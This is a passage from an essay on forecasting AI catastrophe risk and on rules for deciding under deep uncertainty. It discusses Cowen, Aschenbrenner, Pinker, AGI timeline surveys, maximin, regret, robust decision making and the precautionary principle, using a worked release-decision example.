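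His complaint about vagueness is fair, though. "Distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, and a government might reasonably respond to those very differently. But a single figure doesn't show how little evidence it may be based on. Ellsberg's players treated known and unknown odds differently, and a forecaster who says "between 1% and 30%" tells a decision-maker more than one who says "10%".

### Aschenbrenner's reply

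In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner noted that a year before writing his essay, Cowen had said that forecasts of AGI arriving soon made his head hurt, and had more or less argued that nobody could predict such a thing. Cowen changed his mind after AI advanced quickly. Aschenbrenner added that many of the people who had foreseen this progress were building the systems, and were also worried because they did not know how to control more powerful ones.

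This is good evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast AI at all. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because predicting how capable a machine will be is a different skill from predicting how it will affect society. A selection effect also weakens the evidence, because most new technologies have builders who expect them to succeed, and the builders who happened to choose a successful one will look farsighted afterwards.

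Aschenbrenner is more persuasive about what to do. He agreed with Cowen that people should put little weight on any specific scenario, but thought they could want reliable control over a very powerful technology without believing a particular forecast. He compared AI to nuclear weapons, where false alarms during the Cold War nearly caused a disaster that nobody intended. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over the next 20 years, and was optimistic overall. He wanted a huge research effort on alignment, with independent auditors testing powerful models before release, rather than a halt to AI or simply pressing on.

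He also recalled how a German health minister changed his position over about two days in March 2020. The minister first said that covid was nothing to worry about and then that it was inevitable, and both times concluded that there was no need to act. Cowen's claim that the calm is ending anyway can lead to the same mistake, although Cowen did not fully make it himself, since he supported alignment research.

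### Cowen's position in 2026

By 2026 Cowen was making more definite predictions. In August he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, and that the foundations of the technology would survive even if some of the companies went bankrupt. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits think it will* (2026) includes a summary of a talk in which he said that, because of "human bottlenecks", AI would raise annual growth only from about 2% to about 2.5%. He may be right, but someone who makes such a specific forecast about a radical technology cannot dismiss other forecasts just for being specific.

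In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen challenged people who fear AI to back their views by spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level. He argued that most disasters would cause great alarm before the end, so the options would pay out while their owners could still collect. He suspected that worriers don't buy them because deep down they sense that "it really won't be that bad after all".

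The writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone, and sees no point in betting on a market fall in either case. Yglesias (2026) similarly reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that most of the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI was to bet on a boom, for instance by buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Cowen replies that such people could hold those shares and still buy some puts as insurance.

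Whether that insurance would pay depends on how the disaster unfolds. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker describes, the Dow Jones index passes one million before the AI turns on people, so a bet on falling prices would have lost money until the end. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know how to price the dangers of AI, and that one standards body has issued a template that excludes damage by generative AI from many kinds of claim. So if someone who worries about AI doesn't buy puts, that is weak evidence about what they believe and even weaker evidence about what AI will do.

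### Long chains of premises

Cowen's mockery of the "nine-part argument" for AI catastrophe contains a serious objection, which is that a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step toward it is likely. If a conclusion needs nine independent steps to be true, and each has an 80% chance, the probability of all nine is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. A listener who finds each step convincing may accept the conclusion without noticing how much doubt has built up.

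The 13% figure is correct only if the steps are independent. Several steps in an argument about AI may depend on the same fact, such as whether machines can carry out long plans. If that fact makes one step true, it makes the others more likely. In the extreme case where all nine steps are true or false together, the probability that they are all true is 80%. The right figure for each step is its probability given that all the earlier ones are true, which may be much higher than its probability on its own.

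Other arguments may also support the same conclusion. Suppose there are three independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 13% chance. The chance of at least one happening is about 34%. Refuting the argument for one of them would still leave a chance of about 24% from the other two.

A long list of steps can also push an estimate too low. If a critic divides a step with an 80% chance into four smaller ones, each needs a probability of about 95% to give the same result. Many people are reluctant to give a step such a high probability, so the estimate falls each time someone divides one.

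Forecasts of abundance also require multiplying the probabilities of their steps. For AI to make everyone rich, the technology has to work, there has to be enough energy to run it, governments have to allow its use, and the owners have to share the gains. It helps to look for the shortest argument that supports the conclusion. Aschenbrenner's has about two steps: AI will be extremely powerful, and nobody yet knows how to control it reliably. The conclusion depends more on each step than it would in an argument with nine, but critics can see which claims to challenge.

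### Incentives to exaggerate

In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI urged the industry to slow down. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the American housing crash, called the push "self-serving", according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S. on the AI apocalypse*. He argued that warnings make a company's product sound impressive, while a slowdown protects the company from competitors that are catching up.

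Alexander (2026) replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear to sell products, but it does not show that the fear is justified. The researchers could share a mistake, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer surveys about it. Burry could be right about competition even if every warning is sincere, since a slowdown might still help the leading companies.

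Optimists have incentives too, as when a company promises investors abundance. When people on either side have a stake in a forecast, that is a reason to rely less on their word and more on evidence that others can check.

### Whether the estimates are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on no validated model or method. They published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in 2026, saying that the estimates had become no more rigorous. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, readers would ask for the evidence, and they think readers should do the same with an estimate of extinction risk. They support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a large forecasting panel on AI.

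They are right that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at one in five and at one in three, and no calculation would show which estimate is better. Forecasters usually earn credibility over many predictions, by showing that events they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, and success in forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to it.

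Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public. If they are right, the same applies to officials who waive safety rules or spend public money because they expect AI to bring enormous wealth.

But an unknown probability may still be high. If a bridge inspector's instruments fail, nobody knows the chance that the bridge will collapse, and that is no reason to drive across it. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case against treating a figure of 10% as a measurement. They would need a separate argument to show that a government may act as though the probability were close to zero.

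In a review for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and need preparation. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide what counts as plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments do not plan for alien invasion, so planners make a rough judgement of probability even when they don't write down a number.

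### "Little will change" is also a forecast

Expecting AI to level off, or the economy to carry on much as before, is also a forecast. It can be wrong, so it needs a defence, though people often treat it as if it doesn't.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, lists times when he thinks Pinker was wrong in this way. Pinker was already doubtful in 2019, around the time of the language model GPT-2. In 2022, when models failed at simple sums about trophies on a table, he guessed that larger versions would not overcome such failures. In 2023, he said of the AI of the day, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models did these sums and much harder ones. Alexander is arguing against Pinker, so his account may be biased, but Pinker has conceded part of the point. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in September 2026 that he admits he underestimated how capable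 language models would become.

Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so now, or just short of human ability. That is a good reply to anyone who assumes progress will stop soon. But it doesn't show when progress will stop, so his own claim that AI will pass human intelligence also needs an argument that progress will continue long enough. Pinker mainly objects that intelligence is not a single quantity, and that any system must learn about the world by slow observation and experiment. If so, an all-knowing machine is unlikely, but a machine could fall far short of that and still outdo people at most work.

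The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) gives his forecast a date in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. He will probably be right, but we will learn little from that about who understood the danger, because someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance over 20 years, as Aschenbrenner did, also expects people to be alive in 2031.

### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because they often date different events.

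| Who, and when they answered | Event | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2116 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power, early 2026 | AGI, under differing definitions | The 2030s |
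| Some forecasters, including leaders at top AI companies, early 2026 | AGI, under differing definitions | Within one to four years |

The first four rows come from two surveys that Sarma and colleagues discuss. In one year, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey still put the two events 69 years apart. Some gap makes sense because full automation requires employers to use the machines, but a gap this large suggests the respondents did not have one consistent picture of the future. The wording of a question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

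The last two rows, also from that review, give much earlier dates. Different definitions of AGI explain some of the gap, but Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data also often disagree widely.

A median date can also mislead if it assumes the event will happen. Suppose a panel gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100, and a median arrival year of 2060 if it does. Its answers imply roughly a 30% chance of AGI by 2060 (half of 60%), not 50%.

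Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. This suggests that newer forecasters think the older dates were too late, but it does not show that the new dates are right. No AGI forecasts have been resolved yet, so nobody's accuracy in making them can be checked. The methods are also not fully independent, because the people behind them read the same news.

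Over shorter periods, forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, recorded predictions for the end of 2025. She was somewhat too optimistic about scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. The bet described in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* went badly for the pessimist. According to one commenter, its conditions for a crash can no longer be met, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already passed the revenue thresholds for 2026. Investors in the internet companies of the late 1990s were too optimistic. Cowen notes that few of them recognised a bubble until it burst, although Amazon and Google went on growing.

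*AI 2027* places the killing of humanity in 2030, so 2027 must refer to an earlier milestone. Pinker, writing in November 2026, points out that 2027 was only weeks away and that the authors had called it their modal year, meaning the most likely one. But their median dates, by which they thought the milestone as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, spread the rest thinly over the next 30 years, and truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while expecting to wait longer. If 2027 passes without the milestone, how much that counts against the forecast will depend on how likely its authors thought the milestone was by then.

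### Judging a forecast step by step

Suppose a minister hears that AI will bring an age of abundance and wants to know how seriously to take it.

1. **State the claim precisely.** "Abundance" could mean almost anything. "American output per person will grow by more than 5% a year on average from 2031 to 2035" names an event and a date, and official statistics will show whether it happened.

2. **Try several reference classes.** American growth stayed near 2% a year through the spread of electricity and computers, which makes 5% look very unlikely. Japan after the war, and China after 1980, grew faster than 5% for many years, though largely by adopting technology that others had invented. The industrial revolution raised the rate of growth itself, but over generations. The minister should ask which features AI shares with each case, and whether any adviser settled on a class only after seeing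 the answer it gave.

3. **Give a range.** An adviser who takes all three cases seriously might say 2% to 15%. These figures are only an illustration, but the width of the range shows how far the answer depends on the choice of cases. If the minister would make the same decision at 2% as at 15%, nobody needs to narrow it further.

4. **Say what would move the estimate.** Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their slower scenarios if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. The adviser should also name evidence that would lower the estimate, such as several years in which AI keeps improving but businesses produce little more than before. If nothing could lower it, the adviser is no longer making a forecast.

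Even a well-made forecast may not help with a decision. Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers who learn that an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether their actions would change that chance. A regulator deciding whether to license an AI system therefore needs two estimates of the chance of disaster, one if the licence is granted and one if it is not.

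## Choose a rule for deciding without reliable probabilities

A regulator who cannot get reliable estimates of the chance of disaster still has to decide. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for such decisions, which often lead to different choices. An invented example helps compare them. A government agency can release a new technology to everyone at once, release it in stages to a growing number of users, or hold it back. The technology may be a boon, a fizzle (it works but changes little) or, because of a hidden flaw, a disaster.

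| Option | Boon | Fizzle | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 10 | −400 |
| Staged release | 60 | 5 | −60 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers measure how good or bad each result would be, in arbitrary units. The columns describe what the technology is like, so the agency's choice affects how much people gain or suffer but not which column is true. Staged release does less good if the technology is a boon, because fewer people benefit early on, but less harm if it is a disaster, because the agency can stop when the first users come to harm.

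The agency should first check whether one option is at least as good as another in every column and better in at least one. Helgeson notes that this comparison can sometimes rank options without probabilities. It doesn't help here, because full release is best in the first two columns and holding back is best in the third.

### Maximin

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −400 for full release, −60 for staged release and 0 for holding back, so the agency holds back.

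This rule requires no probabilities and guarantees a result no worse than a known minimum. It makes most sense when no later gain could make up for a loss, or when an opponent can respond to the decision. A security team, for example, should expect attackers to look for the weakest point.

But maximin ignores everything except the worst case. If full release gained a million in a boon and lost only 1 in a disaster, the agency would still hold back. Almost any action could conceivably end terribly, so someone who applied the rule strictly would rarely do anything new.

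The result also depends on the assumption that holding back is harmless. Suppose the technology, if it is a boon, would prevent an epidemic, so that holding it back would have a payoff of −80. That would be the worst payoff for holding back, and maximin would then favour staged release. Anyone who argues from the worst case should therefore also list the worst cases of holding back.

### Minimax regret

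An option's regret in a column is the difference between its value and the best value in that column. Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if boon | Regret if fizzle | Regret if disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Staged release | 40 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Holding back | 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

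The agency chooses staged release. Unlike maximin, this rule counts a missed benefit as a loss, which is why holding back no longer wins.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes gave another reason for measuring regret, which is that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish afterwards (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020, *Tough enough?*). That is probably true of officials, but it gives the public a weaker reason to want the rule, because people harmed in a disaster care about the harm whether or not the official could have done better.

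A more general problem is that regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone suggests a fourth option: hold the technology back and develop a defence that other countries would buy if the technology proved dangerous. This pays 50 in a disaster and loses 20 otherwise. The best payoff in the disaster column rises from 0 to 50, so the largest regret for staged release rises from 60 to 110. The largest regret for holding back stays at 100, and for the new option it is 120. The agency therefore switches from staged release to holding back, although the payoffs of both are unchanged and it has rejected the new option. An adviser could change the agency's choice in this way by adding options that nobody would choose.

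### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between looking only at the worst case and looking only at the best. The decision-maker gives a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, to each option's worst payoff and the remaining weight to its best.

- Full release: 100(1 − *w*) − 400*w* = 100 − 500*w*
- Staged release: 60(1 − *w*) − 60*w* = 60 − 120*w*
- Holding back: 0

Full release scores highest when *w* is below about 0.105, staged release scores highest from there up to 0.5, and holding back scores highest above 0.5. Setting *w* to 1 gives maximin.

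The rule lets officials see how far they differ in pessimism. But no evidence about the technology could show what the weight should be, so an official who already wants full release can choose a weight that favors it, such as 0.1. The rule also ignores outcomes between the best and the worst, so staged release would get the same score if its value in a fizzle were 59 instead of 5.

### Equal probabilities

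Another rule, usually credited to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to give every column the same probability when there is no reason to think one is more likely than another. The average payoff is then about −97 for full release, 1.7 for staged release and 0 for holding back, so staged release is the best choice under this rule by a narrow margin.

This rule takes every column into account, but the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the agency splits "disaster" into accidents and deliberate misuse, with the same payoffs for each, staged release averages −13.75 across the four columns, so the agency holds back. If it keeps one disaster column but lists nine kinds of boon, full release wins. People who estimate the chance of extinction by counting scenarios make the same mistake.

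### Expected value

Suppose the best estimates from the agency's advisers are 50% for a boon, 45% for a fizzle and 5% for a disaster. An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

- Full release: 50 + 4.5 − 20 = 34.5
- Staged release: 30 + 2.25 − 3 = 29.25
- Holding back: 0

Full release has the highest expected value, but a small change in the estimates would reverse the result. If the chance of a boon stays at 50% and the chance of disaster is *p*, full release is worth 55 − 410*p* and staged release is worth 32.5 − 65*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 6.5%. Above that, staged release is better, and it remains better than holding back until *p* reaches 50%.

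The choice depends on the payoffs as much as the probabilities, so the advisers could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. If a critic thinks a disaster after full release would be ten times worse, at −4,000, the switch to staged release comes at a probability of about 0.6% instead of 6.5%.

### Maxmin expected utility

Advisers who cannot agree on a single probability may still accept a range. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for such cases, called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected value across the range, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. The rule can explain the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urn.

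Suppose the advisers accept a 50% chance of a boon but put the chance of disaster anywhere from 1% to 30%. Full release and staged release both do worst at 30%, where full release is worth −68 and staged release is worth 13. Holding back is worth 0 whatever the chance of disaster. Staged release has the highest worst-case value, so the agency chooses it.

The rule uses more of the evidence than maximin does, since it excludes probabilities that nobody credible defends. But someone has to set the limits on the probabilities, and two careful panels could easily disagree by enough to change the decision. If the upper limit on the chance of disaster were 6%, the agency would choose full release, but at 7% it would choose staged release. If the chance of a boon could be as low as 20% when the chance of disaster is 30%, staged release would be worth −3.5 in that case and the agency would hold back.

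Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives too much weight to the most extreme probabilities. It can favor an option that does slightly better at the edge of the range over one that does well at every moderate probability.

They also discuss a more permissive rule, which allows any option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. If the probability of disaster is between 1% and 30%, the rule allows full release and staged release but not holding back, because staged release has a higher expected value than holding back throughout that range. Advisers who disagree about the probability can therefore still agree to reject holding back, but they need another reason to choose between full and staged release.

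### The case for a single probability

Many philosophers and statisticians reject all these alternatives to expected value. Bayesians, who represent uncertainty by a single set of probabilities and revise it as evidence arrives, think a decision-maker should always settle on a best estimate. The philosopher John Broome advised in 2012, writing about climate change, "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded" (quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad). Savage's proof about consistent bets is part of that foundation.

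Bayesians can apply the same reasoning to the agency. If it thinks a boon has a 50% chance and still holds back, it is acting as though a disaster were just as likely. It should be able to defend that assumption, but maximin lets it avoid doing so.

Ordinary expected value can also favor caution, without any special rule. An official who finds 5% and 30% equally credible as the chance of disaster can average them to get 17.5%. At that figure, staged release is worth about 21 and full release about −17, so expected value favors staged release.

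The main worry about this approach, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, is that a policy that looks best on someone's best guess may be catastrophic on other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. If the probability of disaster is 5%, full release beats staged release by about 5, but at 30% it loses by 81. A Bayesian would answer that if 30% is worth taking seriously, it should have some weight in the average. Even a 7% chance that the right figure is 30% rather than 5% would raise the average probability enough to favour staged release.

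This answer is convincing for one person who is willing to choose the weights. It is less helpful to a committee whose members disagree about the weights, since averaging them may produce a number that no member believes. The agency can often avoid the problem by first calculating the probability of disaster at which its choice would change. Its members may agree that the probability is above 6.5% even if they never agree on an exact figure.

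### Robust Decision Making

Real decisions involve many more possibilities than three columns can show. Around 2000, researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method that uses computers to search for a robust strategy. Such a strategy does acceptably well across many futures, even if it is best in none. RDM has four steps, which people repeat as needed.

1. **Frame the decision.** The people involved agree on a list of goals, available strategies and uncertain factors, and on what would count as failure. Analysts build or borrow a computer model that connects them.
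2. **Run the strategies.** The computer calculates how each strategy would perform under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Each combination is one possible future.
3. **Find the conditions for failure.** Statistical software looks for a short description of the futures in which a strategy fails, such as "low rainfall together with expensive imports".
4. **Compare and revise.** Decision-makers consider whether those conditions are plausible enough to matter, what it would cost to guard against them, and whether a changed strategy would do better.

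RDM starts with a plan and looks for futures in which it would fail, whereas the usual procedure is to predict the future and choose the best plan for it. In Helgeson's simplified example, analysts studying Boston's water supply set a target of fully meeting demand with 95% reliability in any given year. They worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss that target. Climate scientists then needed only to judge how likely those combinations were, which is easier than forecasting the local climate in detail.

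This requires using models differently. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) recalls Bankes's distinction between consolidative and exploratory modelling. Consolidative modelling combines established knowledge into one credible substitute for the real system. Exploratory modelling assumes that many models are plausible and examines how the conclusions change from one to another. An exploratory model may be useful even if no single run is a good forecast.

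The agency can do a small version by hand. It keeps the chance of a boon at 50%, but varies the chance of disaster from 1% to 30% and the loss from a disaster after staged release from 60 to 400. It counts staged release as a failure if its expected value is below zero. When the loss is 60, staged release never fails. When the loss is 200, it fails if the chance of disaster is above about 16%, and when the loss is 400, above about 8%.

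So staged release fails only if a disaster is fairly likely and stopping the release does little to limit the damage. The agency should therefore investigate whether stopping would work. Stopping might not work for software that users can copy, or for an organism that breeds in the wild. If it wouldn't, the agency could change the plan, for example by keeping the software on computers it can shut down.

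### A water agency in California

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency had written a 25-year plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, but the plan did not consider climate change.

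RAND tested the agency's plan in 200 simulated cases, which differed in their assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water, how well the agency would carry out the plan, and other factors. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

Analysts then looked for what the failures had in common. The plan generally did well unless three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it that reached underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

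The biggest improvement came from making the plan adaptive. The agency would take the same first steps, but every five years it would check the gap between projected supply and demand and act if the gap passed a set limit. That change alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also included early work on recycling and on storing surplus water for dry years, and these additions reduced the failures to 25. A more ambitious package would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

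The 120 failures are 60% of the cases that RAND ran. They don't give the original plan's chance of failing, because nobody had shown that those cases were equally likely. The improvement also depends on managers making the checks and acting on them. The account comes from the people who developed the method, and simulated savings are not evidence of real ones. But the analysis replaced a general argument about climate change with three specific conditions that the agency could monitor. Lempert and colleagues say it helped build agreement even among customers who doubted climate change.

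They also describe a case in which the method showed that an official estimate depended on one assumption. In 2007 the United States Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the two most important were the likelihood of a large attack and how much Congress would pay the uninsured. With almost any other assumption about those payments, the two bodies would have reached the opposite conclusion.

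### Is robust satisficing a good rule?

RDM helps people understand a decision, but they still have to make it. Its developers usually recommend robust satisficing, which means preferring the strategy that gives good enough results, rather than the best possible ones, across the widest range of futures.

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is a sound rule, starting with the claim that it works in practice. The RAND researchers have said that such claims need empirical tests, but when Mogensen and Thorstad wrote in 2020, the method was too new to have a record on decisions whose effects take decades to appear. The failures of prediction-based methods are weak support for it, since they would equally support many other alternatives. So the case for robust satisficing has to depend on whether it makes sense in principle.

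Judging a strategy by whether it succeeds in most futures may bring probabilities back unnoticed, because someone has to decide how much each future counts. Counting each of 200 simulated cases once, for example, looks very much like giving them equal probabilities, with all the problems of that rule.

RDM can also count probability estimates instead of futures, by asking how many of the estimates compatible with the evidence give a strategy an acceptable expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad see a possible defence in this version. Exactly one future will happen, but there may be no single correct estimate, because the right response to vague evidence is a vague opinion. In that case, the weights on the estimates are not probabilities of anything. However, supporters of RDM often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct estimate exists. They can use this defence only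 if they change how they describe their position.

To explain why one might aim for acceptable results instead of the best ones, Mogensen and Thorstad compare the different probability estimates to voters. Under the domain criterion, an older rule that inspired RDM's developers, each estimate counts as one vote for the option with the highest expected value. Similar options can then split the vote, as they do in the agency's decision. If every possible combination of probabilities for the three columns has one vote, holding back gets about 46%, staged release 42% and full release 12%. Holding back wins, even though staged release would beat it by 54% to 46% if full release were not an option.

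Robust satisficing works more like approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable candidate, so two similar options need not take votes from each other. Mogensen and Thorstad find this a strong reason to prefer robust satisficing to the domain criterion, but only if the standard for an acceptable result stays fixed when the list of options changes.

RDM studies usually define an acceptable result as one with small regret, so whether an option is acceptable depends on which other options are available. If the agency accepts a regret of up to 60, staged release is acceptable in all three columns and each of the other options in two. Adding the defence project raises the regret of staged release in a disaster to 110, and staged release loses its lead. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute standard, such as "lose no more than 100". They add that this suits catastrophes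 better, since an uninhabitable planet is a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

A fixed standard may not settle the choice, though. Staged release and holding back both keep losses below 100 in every column, so the agency needs another way to choose between them. If it raises the standard to a gain of at least 5, full release and staged release tie because each meets it in two columns. The people who set the standard are therefore making much of the decision, and they should have to defend the level they choose.

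Satisficing could also permit someone to choose an option that is worse than another in every future, if both are good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating an acceptable result as one requirement rather than the whole rule, so that decision-makers can still reject the worse option. They reach no firm verdict, and note that other voting methods that set no standard of acceptability might do better. Their caution seems fair. Robust satisficing is a sensible way to screen options, but it still requires judgements about probability and value.

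### How far the method has reached AI policy

The closest published application concerns self-driving cars. *The Enemy of Good* (Groves, 2017) compares policies that would allow them on the road when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures that Groves and Nidhi Kalra simulated for the United States. In one comparison, introducing 10% safer cars in 2020 saved 1.1 million lives by 2070, while waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars saved 580,000.

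Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, possibly causing the greatest loss of life of all. The simulations apparently did not include such a backlash, so the agreement among 500 futures supports going ahead early less strongly than it seems to. Kalra thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company working on self-driving vehicles and said this had no influence on the research.

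The study is a limited guide to more general AI. Car crashes are frequent and each does limited damage, so researchers have plenty of data and regulators can correct mistakes. For disasters caused by highly capable AI systems, researchers might not have enough data and regulators might not be able to correct mistakes.

In AI policy more broadly, researchers have proposed these methods more often than they have applied them. *Rebooting AI Governance* argues for using them, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early, adjust rules as conditions change, and set risk thresholds that suit complex systems. Nobody has yet tested these principles by running rival policies through simulated futures.

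Some recent work shares part of the method. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used generative AI to rewrite and evaluate large numbers of scenarios. This covers more futures than a panel of experts could write, but it relies on an AI system to judge what would happen. RDM instead uses a model whose assumptions people can inspect and vary one at a time. Rich Girven reports that his team ran 52 exercises about AGI crises, using nine scenarios. The exercises can show how officials behave under pressure, but nine scenarios are too few to map the conditions in which a policy fails.

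The Society for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty has included sessions on AI in the programme for its *2026 annual meeting* in November, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of whether to release, slow or halt the most advanced AI systems.

A likely reason is the lack of a suitable model. RAND could describe California's water supply using well-understood facts about rainfall, storage and demand. There is no comparable agreement about how AI capabilities, competition between companies and government actions combine to produce harm or benefit. Analysts could run several rival models, but a danger missing from all of them would not appear in any simulated future, however many they ran.

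## Decide how much caution the uncertainty justifies

Analysts who have no good model of how a technology could do harm still have to advise on how careful to be. Their ignorance alone favours neither caution nor speed, because they usually know as little about the effects of doing without the technology as they do about the effects of releasing it.

An argument for caution needs some of these further premises:

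1. There is a realistic way for the technology to do severe harm, and doing without it is less likely to cause harm on the same scale.
2. The harm would be hard to undo, while most of the benefit would still be available later.
3. The proposed precaution would make the harm less likely or less severe.
4. A delay would teach people something, or give them time to prepare.

The first and third are always necessary. The second and fourth matter most when the proposal is to wait rather than to give up the technology. An argument for speed needs its own premises, such as that waiting causes deaths, that we would learn nothing from it, or that someone else will go ahead anyway.

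### Weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Two well-known versions differ greatly in what they require. Governments adopted the weaker one at a United Nations conference in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. A group of scientists, lawyers, officials and campaigners wrote the stronger one in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin.

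| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Threats of harm to health or the environment |
| What follows | Scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing protection | People should take precautionary measures |
| Cost | Measures should be cost-effective | No such condition |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

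The Rio version of the precautionary principle rules out one bad argument, that nobody needs to act because nobody has proved the danger, but it leaves almost everything else open. A government could study a threat, decide that the available protection costs too much, and still comply with the principle.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose an agency is deciding whether to release a new vaccine. Releasing it could cause side effects, and withholding it could let people die of the disease. Nobody can prove that either choice is harmless, so an agency that applied the rule evenly would have to reject both. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice some dangers more than others. They can picture a new product's harms more easily than the deaths it would prevent.

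A defender could reply that the Wingspread rule covers activities, and that withholding a vaccine is not one. The defender then has to explain why a death that officials cause is worse than one they allow. That view may be reasonable for a private person, but it is harder to defend for a health agency, whose job is to prevent both kinds of death.

A better reply is to restrict the principle to catastrophes. Sunstein accepts a narrower rule of this kind, which takes costs into account. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, would have people use maximin only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He also excludes unrealistic outcomes. Daniel Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds a consistency test, which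 a precaution fails if the rule that recommends it would also forbid it because of its side effects.

These restrictions answer Sunstein's objection but make the principle less useful for transformative technologies. Gardiner's second condition fails whenever the technology might cure a major disease, because people care a great deal about that gain. Steel's test is hard to pass if holding back could also end in catastrophe.

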